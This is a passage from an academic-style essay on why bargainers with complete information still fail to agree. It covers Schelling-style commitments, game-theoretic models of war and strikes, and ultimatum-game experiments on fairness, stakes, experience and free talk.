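A bargainer can insist on a large share without feeling entitled to it. In the opening example, B may have no pride and no doubts about A's payoffs, and hold out only because it expects to earn more that way. It gambles that A will give way, but A doesn't. On this view, two selfish players who know each other's payoffs can still deadlock, for reasons Fearon doesn't list.

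Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to choose. If a seller can no longer lower her price, the buyer must pay it or go without, and he will pay if he still profits. Schelling wrote later that if each side knows what the other would accept, the object is "to be first with a firm offer". Baliga and Sjöström (2024) quote this passage in *Causes of War*. In it, Schelling goes on to imagine bargaining by post, where an offer binds the writer on signing but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. If two letters cross, each bargainer is bound to terms that the other can no longer accept, and there is no sale.

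### Demanding seven or staying flexible

Suppose two players divide 10. Before they meet, each either commits to demanding 7 or stays flexible, without seeing the other's choice. A flexible player accepts 3 from an opponent who has committed to 7, and two flexible players take 5 each. If both commit to 7, both get nothing. The table shows one player's payoff.

| | Opponent demands 7 | Opponent stays flexible |
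|---|---|---|
| Demand 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Stay flexible | 3 | 5 |

A player does best by committing to a demand of 7 if the opponent stays flexible, and by staying flexible if the opponent commits. This gives two equilibria in which exactly one player commits, and each player prefers the one in which it is the one committed. If nothing distinguishes the players, it is more natural to look for an equilibrium in which both use the same strategy.

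Let p be the probability that the opponent commits. Committing to a demand of 7 yields 7(1 − p) on average, and staying flexible yields 3p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 2p. The two are equal when p = 0.4. If each player commits with that probability, neither can do better by changing, and both commit in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of bargains. Each expects 4.2, compared with 5 if both stayed flexible. Neither player has hidden any facts from the other, but each must choose without knowing the choice the opponent is making at the same moment.

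The failure rate depends heavily on the size of the demand. For a demand of d between 5 and 10, each player commits with probability (d − 5)/5. Bargains fail 4% of the time if the only available demand is 6 and 64% of the time if it is 9. The rate is higher at 9 because a flexible player would receive only 1 and so has little to lose by committing too. The 16% failure rate for a demand of 7 matches the rate in Vienna, but demands of 6.5 and 7.5 would have given 9% and 25%, so the match is not evidence for the model.

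### Commitments that may not hold

Attempts to commit to a position sometimes fail. A government may announce that it will never give up a province and then find that it can do so without much embarrassment. Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, modeled this uncertainty. Two bargainers decide at the same time whether to attempt a commitment and what to demand. If their demands are incompatible, each then chooses whether to stand firm or back down at a cost. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, notes that this cost was private information, and that every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement when a high cost is unlikely. The risk arises because an aggressive demand is worth trying if the other side will probably be able to retreat, and when both sides reason this way, occasionally neither backs down.

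Crawford's bargainers therefore do have a secret by the time they decide whether to back down. The simplest version of the model removes this secret. Each attempt to commit succeeds with a known probability q, and nobody can tell in advance whether it will. In 2008 Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen added a small cost of trying and found, as Baliga and Sjöström report, that both players will try to commit and that each will demand the most that an uncommitted opponent would accept. Conflict occurs when both attempts succeed, which happens with probability q².

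In the opening example, fighting is worth 60 to A and 20 to B. Suppose they will settle on 70–30 if neither is bound, and that each attempt to commit succeeds with probability q = 0.4. A will try to bind itself to 80, and B to 40. If B's attempt succeeds, A gets 60 whether it gives in or fights, so A loses nothing by being bound as well. If B's attempt fails, a successful commitment raises A's share from 70 to 80. Trying is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.6 × 10 = 2.4 points to A if B also tries, and 4 points if B doesn't. The same is true for B. If trying costs each of them less than 2.4 points, both will try, and they will fight 16% of the time because both attempts succeed.

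This version has no peaceful equilibrium, so it answers Powell's doubts about costly equilibria better than the 7-or-flexible game does. But the result requires commitments that might fail. At q = 0.9, trying to commit adds only 0.9 points against an opponent who is certain to try, and at q = 1 it adds nothing, so even a tiny cost of trying would lead one side to hold back once it expected the other to commit. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* shows that as both sides' power to commit approaches zero, outcomes converge to a generalized form of Nash's bargaining solution, in which nothing is wasted.

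The calculation also casts doubt on this explanation of B's original demand for 50, since a selfish B that knew A's payoffs would never commit to demanding more than 40.

In a related model, Baliga and Sjöström find that making war more destructive can make it more likely. Suppose two equally strong sides hold 50 each and would each lose 10 by fighting. An attempt to commit succeeds half the time and reduces a side's payoff by between 0 and 10, with every amount equally likely and known only to that side. In equilibrium, each side tries with probability 0.4, and war follows 4% of the time. If each would lose 20 by fighting instead, each tries with probability two-thirds, and war follows 11% of the time. An uncommitted side will concede more to avoid a more destructive war, so the other side gains more by committing.

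Baliga and Sjöström's historical example is the Ohio River Valley in the 1750s. Britain and France sent expeditions and built forts to establish claims, though according to one historian, neither government wanted a war. Local commanders clashed in ways their governments had not foreseen, and neither side could then back down. The case fits the idea of colliding commitments, but it also involved subordinates acting on their own, which the model does not include.

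### Binding oneself to a demand or to a deal

In Fearon's commitment problem, a deal fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it. In Schelling's, a deal fails because both sides have bound themselves to incompatible demands. Enforcement largely solves the first problem, as it did in Quek's experiment. But if two players have each committed to getting 7 out of 10, there is no deal for a computer or a court to enforce. Courts may even make the second problem worse. A firm could sign a contract to pay a third party a ruinous penalty if it ever accepted less than 7, and an effective legal system would make that commitment believable.

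A rationalist can reply that this is still a commitment problem, because both sides would like to promise not to bind themselves to demands and cannot. Baliga and Sjöström agree that such a promise would prevent war in their model. They rule it out because, like Schelling, they regard these tactics as part of bargaining itself, so there is no earlier stage at which the sides could renounce them. The term "commitment problem" can be stretched to cover both this case and fear of betrayal, but better enforcement of agreements helps with fear of betrayal, while incompatible demands call for a rule against binding oneself before the talks.

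Firm demands are powerful only because the other side cannot make a deal with someone else. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that when a group needs unanimity, there is always an equilibrium in which commitments waste some of the total, whereas under majority rules every equilibrium is efficient. Any bargain between two parties falls under the unanimity case, since both must agree.

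### Fighting on to avoid a worse settlement

A dispute can drag on even if neither side binds itself. In 1991 Raquel Fernandez and Jacob Glazer modelled a firm and a union that bargain over wages with complete information, and found equilibria in which the union strikes. *The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev 2003) develops a similar model of two states that can each hurt the other. The states take turns proposing how to divide a stream of benefits, and after each rejection they either fight or keep the peace for one period. Slantchev designed the model to favour peace. Neither side gains anything from fighting, both like peace best, and peace is an equilibrium.

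Suppose the two states share 10 per period equally, a period of fighting leaves both with nothing, and each values the next period at 99% of the present one. Slantchev's formulas then allow an immediate settlement that gives one state only about 2.5 per period, or one that gives the other state equally little. The disadvantaged state accepts because it expects an attack whenever it refuses. The favoured state is willing to attack because it would lose less from a period of fighting than from giving up such good terms.

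Now suppose both states expect to fight for 20 periods and then return to 5–5. Both also expect that a state that stops fighting or makes a serious offer before then will end up with the 2.5 settlement. Fighting on is worth 0.99²⁰ × 5, or about 4.1 per period on average, which is more than 2.5, so neither stops. They fight for all 20 periods, although at every moment both would prefer to settle on 5–5 immediately. This is a delay rather than a permanent failure, but it becomes a deadlock if a deadline passes before they settle.

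Slantchev illustrates the argument with the Vietnam War under President Johnson, when neither side seriously tried to start negotiations because each thought that stopping early would give the other an advantage. But the governments in that war hardly had complete information. Slantchev also suggests that real states may come to expect a penalty for offering peace because the offer looks like a sign of weakness, and that explanation relies on private information. He admits that the model is hard to test because it has so many equilibria. With the same payoffs, a war could last 20 periods, last 40 periods or never start.

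### Tossing a coin or starting again

Two players who understand the 7-or-flexible game could avoid the 16% of failures by tossing a coin first and letting the winner demand 7. Each player's expected payoff would rise from 4.2 to 5. Nobody would have to enforce the result, because the loser would get 3 by staying flexible and nothing by also demanding 7. By contrast, Powell pointed out that the loser of a lottery for an indivisible prize may prefer to fight. A mutual promise to stay flexible would also give each player 5, but it would not hold, since either could gain 2 by breaking it.

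A serious objection to the mixed equilibrium is that players who can talk beforehand and watch the same coin seem to have little reason to randomize separately. They may do so because they would have to agree on the toss before either has committed, and a player who expects to make a firm demand first has no reason to wait. If the players are not equally strong, they also have to agree on the odds, which can cause another dispute.

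A coin toss doesn't solve the problem, though, when players lose little by attempting commitments that may fail. Suppose A loses the toss and knows that B will try to bind itself to 40. Trying to commit is still worth 2.4 points to A, because B's attempt may fail and A gives up nothing if it succeeds. The toss would work only if somebody could stop the loser from trying.

Players can also escape deadlock by renegotiating. After both demand 7, each would gain if they dropped those demands and took 5 each. Irrevocable commitments would prevent this, but most real commitments can be broken at some loss. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, cite theoretical work by Abhinay Muthoo and others in which both sides know what they would lose by backing down and choose freely whether to do it. The bargainers then reach an efficient deal, and commitments typically affect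 only who gets how much. Deadlock is much easier to explain if the bargainers cannot undo their commitments or cannot foresee what they would lose by doing so.

In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) consider commitments that wear off at random. Both sides begin with incompatible demands and reach agreement when one side's commitment lapses, so the conflict delays the deal without preventing it.

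Slantchev's equilibrium is also vulnerable to renegotiation. The punishment is credible because the settlement that hurts one state benefits the other and wastes nothing. But the 20 periods of fighting benefit neither state. If the states could agree to skip them without either having to make the first offer, they would have no reason to fight.

### Experiments on commitment and stubbornness

Few experiments have let fully informed subjects make binding commitments. Chlaß and Miettinen ran one with 288 students in Jena. A proposer and a responder had 12 euros to divide, and if they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Each student played one of three versions for 16 rounds, with a new opponent each round. In the ordinary ultimatum game, the responder set a minimum acceptable offer that the proposer could not see. In the second version, the responder first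 committed to a minimum, which the proposer saw before making an offer. In the third, both players committed at the same time and then saw each other's commitments.

In the second version, a selfish responder should demand 10, since the proposer gets only 2 if they fail to agree, but nobody did. Across the two versions with commitments, responders committed to 6.4 euros on average, and the most common choice was an equal split. When both players could commit, their demands were sometimes incompatible in the early rounds, but by the end almost everyone demanded 5 or 6 and deadlock had practically disappeared. Compared with the ultimatum game, the estimated chance of agreement by the last round was 21 percentage points higher when only the responder could commit and 26 points higher when both could.

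These results suggest that people who can bind themselves do not use that power as ruthlessly as the theory predicts. They do not test Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model, because the commitments could not fail. In the third version, any two commitments that added up to exactly 12 formed an equilibrium, and an equal split was an easy one to find. The players also saw each other's limits before making an offer, while proposers in the ultimatum game had to guess what the responder would accept. This may explain part of the difference in agreement rates. Chlaß and Miettinen favour explanations based on reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities. They argue that inequality aversion alone cannot explain why responders' commitments were so much closer to half than proposers' demands were in the ultimatum game.

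In a 2024 experiment by Chen and co-authors, responders chose both a minimum share and a penalty for backing down from it. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was high enough to make the threat credible, as Schelling would expect. But learning what the proposer had committed to did not change how responders committed, even though a strategist who sees that the other side is already bound to a large share should settle for what remains.

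Bargainers who cannot commit to a demand can still pretend that they never give way. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, take a bargaining model with fully informed players and add a small chance that either player is inflexible. Suppose that inflexible players always demand 7 out of 10. If flexible players gave in to that demand at once, everyone would demand 7, and the demand would no longer be evidence of inflexibility. Two flexible players who both demand 7 may then wait for each other to concede. If a minute's delay reduces what a player will eventually get by 1%, a player who could take 3 now loses 0.03 by waiting. The player gains 4 if the opponent concedes first, so waiting is worthwhile only if the opponent has at least about a 0.75% chance of conceding during that minute.

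In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015) tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory by introducing obstinate types. Subjects imitated the obstinate types' demands, and the results were qualitatively consistent with the theory. People evidently pretend to be more stubborn than they are when some opponents really will not compromise.

But the experiment does not show that fully informed players deadlock, because the players know what each deal pays and don't know whether their opponent can give way. That is private information in Fearon's sense, and a flexible opponent has good reason to hide it. In Abreu and Gul's model, delay disappears as the chance of meeting an inflexible player approaches zero.

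## Whether fairness is private information under another name

In an ultimatum game, the proposer has to guess how much the responder minds getting less than he does, and she has reason not to tell him the truth. Rationalists can therefore argue that their theory explains her refusals. On this view, she was hiding how much unfairness mattered to her, so the players never had complete information as the theory defines it.

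### Guessing how much a responder minds

Fehr and Schmidt's figures show how such a guess can go wrong. Suppose a proposer who cares only about money has 10 to divide. He knows what share of people have each level of envy, but not how envious his responder is. Only four offers are worth considering, because any offer between two of them costs him more than the lower one without persuading anyone else to accept.

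| Offer | Responders who accept | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 30% | 3.00 |
| 2.50 | 60% | 4.50 |
| 3.33 | 90% | 6.00 |
| 4.44 | 100% | 5.56 |

The proposer does best by offering 3.33 and accepting a 10% risk of refusal. The responders who refuse have α = 4. To win them over, he would have to offer everyone another 1.11, which would cost him more than the occasional refusal does. When he meets one of them, both end up with nothing, even though neither has made a mistake and both would have preferred a deal at 4.50.

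If the proposer could see each responder's envy, α, he would offer each her minimum, nobody would refuse, and he would earn about 7.81 on average. Responders would average 2.19 instead of 3. Those without envy would lose most, because they would get almost nothing instead of 3.33. So they have reason to pretend to be easily offended, and the proposer has reason to doubt any responder who says she is. This is Fearon's mechanism, with a hidden attitude in place of a hidden cost of fighting.

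But the same figures predict very few refusals overall. Fehr and Schmidt assume that only 30% of proposers are selfish enough to offer 3.33. Another 30% slightly dislike being ahead and do best by offering 4.44, and the other 40% offer half. Since everyone accepts 4.44 or more, responders should refuse only 3% of all offers. The average offer should be 43%, close to the 40% that Oosterbeek and colleagues found, but the responders in their data refused 16% of offers.

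Assuming more envy does not necessarily raise the predicted refusal rate. If 20% of responders had α = 4 and the rest would still accept 3.33, even a selfish proposer would do better to offer 4.44, and nobody would refuse. A finer mix of attitudes might give a refusal rate above 3%. If it doesn't, proposers must also be misjudging how many people will refuse, or responders must be refusing for some reason besides envy.

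### When neither side wants the available deals

A rationalist can answer the evidence on conflicting principles differently. If each side would rather have nothing than accept the other's principle, no deal existed that both preferred to disagreement, so their failure to agree is consistent with rational bargaining and needs no special explanation.

*A simple experimental test of the Coase conjecture* (Fanning and Kloosterman, 2017) describes a "fair type" who prefers no deal to any deal that pays the other side more than it pays them. Such a player would deadlock with anyone who insisted just as firmly on more than half of the money.

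This reply saves the theory, but it means that an observer can no longer infer the cause of a deadlock from the deadlock alone. If two sides can pass up money because they care about different principles, an observer who sees them do so cannot conclude that either had a secret or would have broken a promise. Fearon also thought that rational states hardly ever lack a deal they both prefer to fighting. A rationalist who often explains failures by differing principles has to abandon the corresponding claim that bargainers hardly ever lack a deal they both prefer to deadlock.

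A rationalist also cannot explain the same failure by saying both that the proposer misjudged what the responder would accept and that their principles left no room for agreement. The first explanation implies that the proposer missed a deal both would have accepted, which the second rules out. Each may be true of some bargains, but a theorist who chooses between them only after seeing each failure has not predicted anything. In most ultimatum games only the first is plausible, because both players would prefer an equal split to nothing.

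### A hidden motive for every refusal

We can always find a level of envy that fits someone's refusal of less than half. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder who refuses s out of 10 must have an envy level α greater than s/(10 − 2s). Someone who refuses 4.80 has an α above 12, and someone who refuses 4.99 has one above about 250. We inferred these values from the refusal itself, so we would need other evidence that the responder was that envious before using them to explain it.

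Such evidence can come from games without bargaining. Fehr and Schmidt discuss an experiment by Fehr and Simon Gächter in which groups of four could contribute money to a common pot. Each contribution benefited the group but cost the contributor more than he got back. Without punishment, most subjects contributed almost nothing by the final round. When subjects could pay to reduce other members' earnings, about 80% contributed everything. Most of the punishment came from contributors and fell on people who had given less, as we would expect if contributors disliked being behind.

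This is evidence of envy apart from the refusals it is meant to explain. But the results are about groups, while the private-information argument is about the particular responder who refused. To assess that argument, we would want to know whether the people who refuse low offers also pay to punish.

There is also evidence that responders judge intentions. If the same person would accept 2 from a random device but refuse it from a proposer, she is not hiding a single number that she could have disclosed beforehand. A rationalist can reply that her type is a complete rule covering every offer, proposer and motive. That reply is consistent, but it makes the theory much harder to test and the remedy less clear, since a bargainer could hardly write down such a rule and may not know it herself.

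### Learning from refusals

If the proposer's only problem is that he does not know what the responder will accept, he should learn from a refusal and make a better offer. Fanning and Kloosterman's experiment tests this idea using the economist Ronald Coase's argument about sellers. A seller whose price is refused will infer that the buyer probably does not value the good much, and will lower the price. Even a keen buyer who expects this will wait. If neither side loses much by waiting, the seller should therefore offer a low price almost immediately.

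In the experiment, a proposer offered a division of 100 chips, and the players continued until the responder accepted. Each refusal reduced the value of the chips by 5%. Suppose the chips are worth the same to both players and a few responders will never take less than half. If a responder refuses 30, the proposer has more reason to think this responder is one of them, so he should offer more. A selfish responder who expects 50 in the next round should refuse anything below 47.5 now. Because proposers cannot tell the two kinds of responder apart, they should offer close to half from the start, even if few people care about fairness.

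The subjects were 236 students at the University of Virginia. Some played this game and others played an ultimatum game, usually against ten opponents in turn. In half the sessions, each chip was worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so an equal division of the money gave the responder 75 chips. The table shows the results of the last five matches.

| | Ultimatum game | Repeated offers |
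|---|---|---|
| Average minimum in first round, equal chip values | 28 chips | 46 chips |
| Average minimum in first round, chips worth more to proposer | 36 chips | 72 chips |
| Value lost, equal chip values | 18% | 8% |
| Value lost, chips worth more to proposer | 20% | 5% |

In the ultimatum game, pairs lost value when offers were refused. With repeated offers, every pair eventually agreed and lost value only through delay. Accepted offers averaged 50.2 chips when chips were worth the same to both players and 74.7 when they were worth more to the proposer, which in both cases divided the money almost exactly equally. In the published version, *An experimental test of the Coase conjecture* (2022), Fanning and Kloosterman report that repeated offers wasted significantly less value than the ultimatum game when chips were worth more to the proposer.

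This is the best evidence for treating fairness as private information. A theory about what proposers do not know correctly predicted both the division and the small loss. It may also explain why most earlier tests of Coase's argument had failed. The experimenters in those tests hid the buyer's value but assumed that everyone cared only about money. A seller who cares about fairness may refuse to lower the price for a buyer who might already be gaining a lot, and a selfish seller can profit by imitating that refusal.

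Private information about fairness does not explain all the results. When chips were worth the same to both players, 57% of responders' first-round minimums were at least 50, compared with 20% in the ultimatum game. Being able to wait gave selfish responders reason to demand 47.5, but only fair types should have insisted on 50. Fanning and Kloosterman suggest that subjects followed rules of thumb. Responders also refused 15% of the first offers that gave them at least half, which envy cannot explain. In the ultimatum game with equal values, proposers would have earned most by offering half, but they offered about 46 on average, so many of the refusals did not result from well-judged risks.

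The experiment also did not reveal anyone's attitude to fairness, so it only compares one offer with many. When many offers were allowed, refusing an unfair one lost a player only 5%, and no deadline made the refusal final. Roth's subjects could also make repeated offers, but they had a deadline and two competing principles, and 10–20% of their bargains failed. In Virginia, when the chips' values differed, 76% of agreements gave the responder exactly 75 chips, so an equal split of chips did not seriously compete with an equal split of money. Learning from refusals seems to work well when both sides recognise the same standard and one is unsure how firmly the other will insist on it.

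### Hiding the money as well

In *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023) ran an experiment in which a buyer made a single offer to a seller. The good was worth 70 or 90 to the buyer and cost the seller 10 or 30, with each amount equally likely. Both players always knew their own figure. Depending on the version, both, one or neither also knew the other's.

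In the experiment, 374 subjects at Wharton and Stanford each played 30 rounds with randomly chosen partners. The table covers the last ten rounds and counts a refused offer as giving the seller nothing.

| Who knew both figures | Seller's share of the possible gain | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | 39% | 12% |
| Seller only | 35% | 11% |
| Buyer only | 35% | 11% |
| Neither | 32% | 14% |

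Hiding how much money was at stake changed the division. When buyers knew both figures, those with a value of 90 offered about 7 units less if the seller could not see that value. They were posing as buyers with a value of 70, which is the kind of misrepresentation Fearon describes, but hiding the money at stake had no significant effect on the refusal rate.

However, a selfish buyer had little reason to risk a refusal. A buyer with a value of 70 who did not know the seller's cost could offer 30 and earn 40 for certain. Offering 10 would earn 60 if the cost was 10 and nothing if it was 30, an average of 30. With a value of 90, the safe offer had a larger advantage. Standard theory therefore predicted almost no refusals in any version, and the similar refusal rates are only weak evidence against it.

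The refusals in the first row are more informative. After 20 rounds of practice, sellers still refused 12% of offers, even though both players were informed about the money. A rationalist can attribute these refusals to hidden attitudes. But then a mediator who was told that "private information" was the cause and disclosed every cost would have helped sellers get a larger share without making agreement noticeably more likely.

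Huang and colleagues also found evidence that the minimum a seller will accept depends on what she thinks the buyer knows. Among sellers who did not know the buyer's value, those with a cost of 30 were 14 percentage points more likely to accept the same offer when the buyer did not know their cost than when the buyer knew it. A seller could excuse a low offer if the buyer might have thought her cost was only 10. The test of intentions is imperfect because sellers may also infer a different buyer's value from the same offer when the buyer is uninformed. But a fixed dislike of unequal amounts does not readily explain the result, and they found that neither selfishness nor Fehr and Schmidt's model predicted the changes across the four versions.

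When Huang and colleagues paid sellers for accurate guesses, those who did not know the buyer's value also overestimated how often low offers came from buyers with a value of 70. Perhaps they wanted to believe the buyer was treating them fairly because that made a low offer easier to accept. If so, some uncertainty can help people agree, and telling both sides everything may make low offers harder to accept.

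### Showing the proposer what the responder will accept

A more direct test is to let the proposer find out the least the responder will accept. In *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game*, Poulsen and Tan (2006) let proposers do this for free. A proposer who cares only about money and learns that the responder's minimum is 8 out of 10 should offer 8 and keep 2. If every proposer is like this and checks the minimum, refusals should disappear.

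Over time, more proposers looked at the responder's minimum, and more of them used it to earn as much as possible. But a substantial share still chose not to look. Most of those who looked met the minimum only if it was half or less. When it was higher, they let the deal fail, although they knew exactly what the responder would accept.

The proposer had been told the responder's minimum, so ignorance of it cannot explain that failure. A rationalist can say instead that the proposer preferred getting nothing to taking a smaller share, so no deal suited both. On that account, the cause is the proposer's own attitude, which disclosing the responder's minimum did not change.

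The experiment still does not show what happens when a proposer knows how much a responder minds unfairness, because a responder who expects the proposer to see her minimum can use it as a demand. Even a responder with no envy should set it high, just as Schelling's bargainers commit themselves. An earlier paper on the experiment, *Can Information Backfire?* (2004), reports that giving proposers the chance to see the minimum raised responders' earnings and lowered proposers', though by less than theory predicts. *Information and endogenous first mover advantages in the ultimatum game* (2007) gives an evolutionary account of the same problem, in which any one proposer gains from cheap and reliable information about minimums, but proposers as a group lose in the long run because responders end up with a larger share.

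### Results that would favour each side

A better test would measure responders' attitudes before they had any reason to exaggerate them. An experimenter could record which offers each responder refused from several proposers, then show that record to half of the responder's later proposers. Responders would not learn that the record would be shared until it was complete.

If refusals almost disappeared when proposers saw the record, but remained at 10–20% when they did not, hidden attitudes would be a good explanation of most refusals in these games. Fehr and Schmidt's model also predicts that selfish proposers who see the record will stop offering everyone 3.33 and will offer almost nothing to some responders and 4.44 to others.

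If refusals remained common, the rationalist explanation would be hard to defend. They might remain common because a person who accepted 2 from a stranger may refuse 2 from somebody who offers it only because he has seen her record. The experimenter could check for this by letting a random device choose some of the offers and telling the responder which ones. If she accepted 2 from the device but not from the informed proposer, she would be objecting to how he had used the information.

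The claim that no acceptable deal existed needs a different test, in which an experimenter measures each side's minimum in advance and predicts that a pair will fail only if the two minimums add up to more than the total. Stated views of fairness cannot substitute for measured minimums, since most of the Vienna pairs with incompatible views still reached a deal. If pairs often failed even though their measured minimums left room for agreement and each side knew the other's minimum, neither hidden attitudes nor incompatible principles would explain the failures. Competing expectations about where to settle, or a gamble that the other side would give way first, would be better explanations.

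## Whether disagreement fades with experience, stakes and talk

Many of the people in these experiments were new to the game, bargained over small sums and could say little or nothing to each other. If that is why they failed to agree, the baseline disagreement rate of 10–20% applies only to beginners in a laboratory, and people who negotiate often, for sums they care about, should fail to agree much less often.

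The results on experience so far are mixed. Bargaining failures became rare with practice in Quek's enforced games and in Jena, but not among the California players who bargained over a hidden total or the fully informed sellers studied by Huang and colleagues.

### What ten rounds taught the proposers

In *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, Slonim and Roth (1998) varied both stakes and experience. In the Slovak Republic in 1994, each subject played ten ultimatum games in the same role against different anonymous opponents. Each pair divided 60, 300 or 1,500 crowns, depending on the session. These amounts were worth about 2.5, 12.5 and 62.5 hours of average wages.

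| Sum to divide | Bargains | Share of all offers refused | Share of offers below half refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 crowns | 240 | 17% | 26% |
| 300 crowns | 330 | 12% | 16% |
| 1,500 crowns | 250 | 9% | 14% |

Responders refused less often when more money was at stake, but practice had no systematic effect on how likely they were to refuse a given offer. Refusals did drop in the tenth round, which Slonim and Roth attributed to either the approaching end or chance.

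Practice did change proposers' offers when the stakes were higher. Those offers slowly fell, while offers in the 60-crown sessions stayed about the same. The curve that Slonim and Roth fitted to the refusals shows why. They give its predictions for offers of 45% and 25%, and the other two rows below follow from the same curve. "Kept" is the share of the total that the proposer earns on average, counting refusals as zero.

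| Offer | 60 crowns: refused | 60 crowns: kept | 1,500 crowns: refused | 1,500 crowns: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 9% | 50% | 2% | 54% |
| 40% | 20% | 48% | 4% | 58% |
| 35% | 38% | 41% | 8% | 60% |
| 25% | 78% | 17% | 33% | 50% |

Some bargains would fail even if proposers learned the game perfectly. With 60 crowns at stake, a proposer who offers 40% earns almost as much as one who offers half, so he has little reason to offer more, even though one responder in five rejects the offer. With 1,500 crowns at stake, he earns the most by offering about 35%, which 8% of responders reject.

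Slonim and Roth explain the falling offers with a model in which players repeat whatever has earned them money. Low offers are accepted more often when the stakes are high, so proposers who try them tend to keep making them.

Responders may have learned in ways that this experiment could not detect. More than three-quarters of the offers were at least 40%, so there were few chances to see whether responders changed how they treated very low offers. There is some evidence that responders do learn when low offers are common and the sums are large.

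Experience can also make people bargain less alike. When Roth and several co-authors ran the ultimatum game in four countries, the differences between countries grew as subjects gained practice. We would expect this if each group was learning a local convention.

### Turning down a month's income

Cameron (1999), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, used much larger stakes than those in Slovakia. In Yogyakarta, Indonesia, 101 pairs of students played two rounds for real money. The first round was for 5,000 rupiah, about $2.50, for every pair. The second was for 5,000, 40,000 or 200,000 rupiah, and the largest sum was about three times the average participant's monthly spending.

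In the second round, responders refused 31% of offers at the lowest stake (8 of 26), 9% at the middle stake (3 of 34) and 10% at the highest (3 of 29). Cameron excluded responders who had misunderstood the game from these figures. Once she allowed for the size of the offers, the difference between the lowest and highest stakes was only just significant (p = 0.045, one-tailed). One man refused 41,000 rupiah, roughly what he spent in a month.

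Small samples also explain why several earlier experiments found no effect of stakes. Slonim and Roth simulated 500 sets of data in which higher stakes did make refusals rarer. They detected the difference between the lowest and highest stakes in fewer than 5% of the sets when they used only the first round, and in every set when they used all ten rounds.

Cameron's proposers did not offer a smaller share when the sum was larger, perhaps because they had more to lose from a refusal. A meta-analysis by Barclay and co-authors also found that stakes had little to no effect on ultimatum offers. Researchers who want to study how people respond to low offers at high stakes therefore have to get proposers to make them.

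In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues ran the game in Indian villages with stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and nudged proposers towards low offers. The largest stake was about a year's income, according to *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a summary of the experiment. At the second-highest stake, about a month's income, responders still refused more than a quarter of the offers. At the highest, only one of 24 responders refused, although proposers offered a smaller percentage than at any other stake.

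If the true refusal rate at the top stake had been 25%, 24 responders would have produced one refusal or none less than 1% of the time, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. But a true rate of 10% would produce one refusal or none about 30% of the time, so we cannot conclude that people stop refusing altogether. Also, few disputes involve a year's income for each side, and refusals were still common for smaller sums that would matter a great deal to most people.

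Play money has the opposite effect. When Cameron asked another 40 pairs to imagine the sums, responders refused 53% of offers in the first round and 45% in the second. People apparently find it easier to act on pride when they lose no money by it, so we should be wary of surveys such as *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?*, in which Novakova and Flegr asked 524 biology students what they would accept.

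### Five minutes of free talk

A responder who can talk and make counteroffers can reject a bad offer without ending the negotiation. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, put very few restrictions on their bargainers. Their 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo played 10 or 12 rounds, each with a new partner. In each round, two participants acting as chicken farmers had five minutes to divide 150 hens, and each earned money from the eggs. They could chat, make and withdraw proposals, or walk out, and both could see what any division would pay each of them.

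Overall, 14% of the pairs failed to agree, but the rate depended heavily on the farms. In the first round, when the farmers were in identical positions, 3% failed. Between 21% and 23% failed in four other rounds, in which equal earnings would have left the stronger farmer worse off than no deal, and a farmer's hens were also more productive on one farm than on the other.

In the fourth round, for example, A's hens laid two eggs each and B's laid one. Without a deal, A would have 90 hens and earn 180, while B would have 30 hens and earn 30. Both would have done at least as well with any deal that gave A between 90 and 120 hens. But to earn the same amount, they would have had to give A 50 hens and B 100. Each would then have earned 100, which is 80 less than A would have earned without a deal.

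In this round, 22% of the pairs failed to agree. About half of those that did agree chose a division that left one farmer with less than that farmer would have earned without a deal. The equal-earnings division also pays the two farmers less in total, 200 compared with 210 without a deal. A high rate of agreement therefore does not always mean that people are bargaining well.

These results also weaken the earlier argument that B could not reasonably expect A to concede half. That argument rested on the Aberdeen experiment, where players rarely agreed on an equal split when one of them would lose by it. In Paris and Tokyo, many players in A's position did concede. The Aberdeen students had earned their disagreement payoffs and could not chat, while Navarro and Veszteg assigned the farms at random. It may be easier to persuade people to give up a windfall than money they have earned.

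Some pairs still failed to agree even though they could talk freely. In 64% of these pairs, the farmer with the lower disagreement payoff refused to earn less than the other farmer, even though the other's opening offer would have paid more than no deal. Navarro and Veszteg suggest that the farmers who refused may have been demonstrating their power to veto a deal. Envy or a belief in equal pay would explain the refusals equally well.

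Practice did not help much either. Players faced three of the situations again three or four rounds later, with a tax that in theory should have made no difference. The failure rate fell from 12% to 10% in one, from 22% to 21% in another, and stayed at 13% in the third. A few rounds of other games is only modest practice, but Quek's players had improved noticeably over a similar number.

Talk may help more when the problem is private information. Camerer and colleagues reviewed experiments in which each side knew something the other didn't. They report fewer disagreements than theory predicts when people talked face to face or sent messages. Disagreements were more common when each side could make only one offer and say nothing, and theory predicted behaviour well in that case.

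### Waiting for the last second

When there is a deadline, a bargainer can wait to see whether the other side gives in. In 1988, Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker drew attention to what economists now call the deadline effect. According to Camerer and colleagues, the large majority of agreements came just before a known deadline.

Suppose you can accept 40 out of 100 now or wait until the last second to accept it, and that if you wait, there is a one-in-ten chance the other player will give in first and leave you with 60. Waiting gives you more on average if fewer than about 6% of last-second acceptances arrive too late. If many players reason this way, most deals will be made just before the deadline, and some acceptances will miss it.

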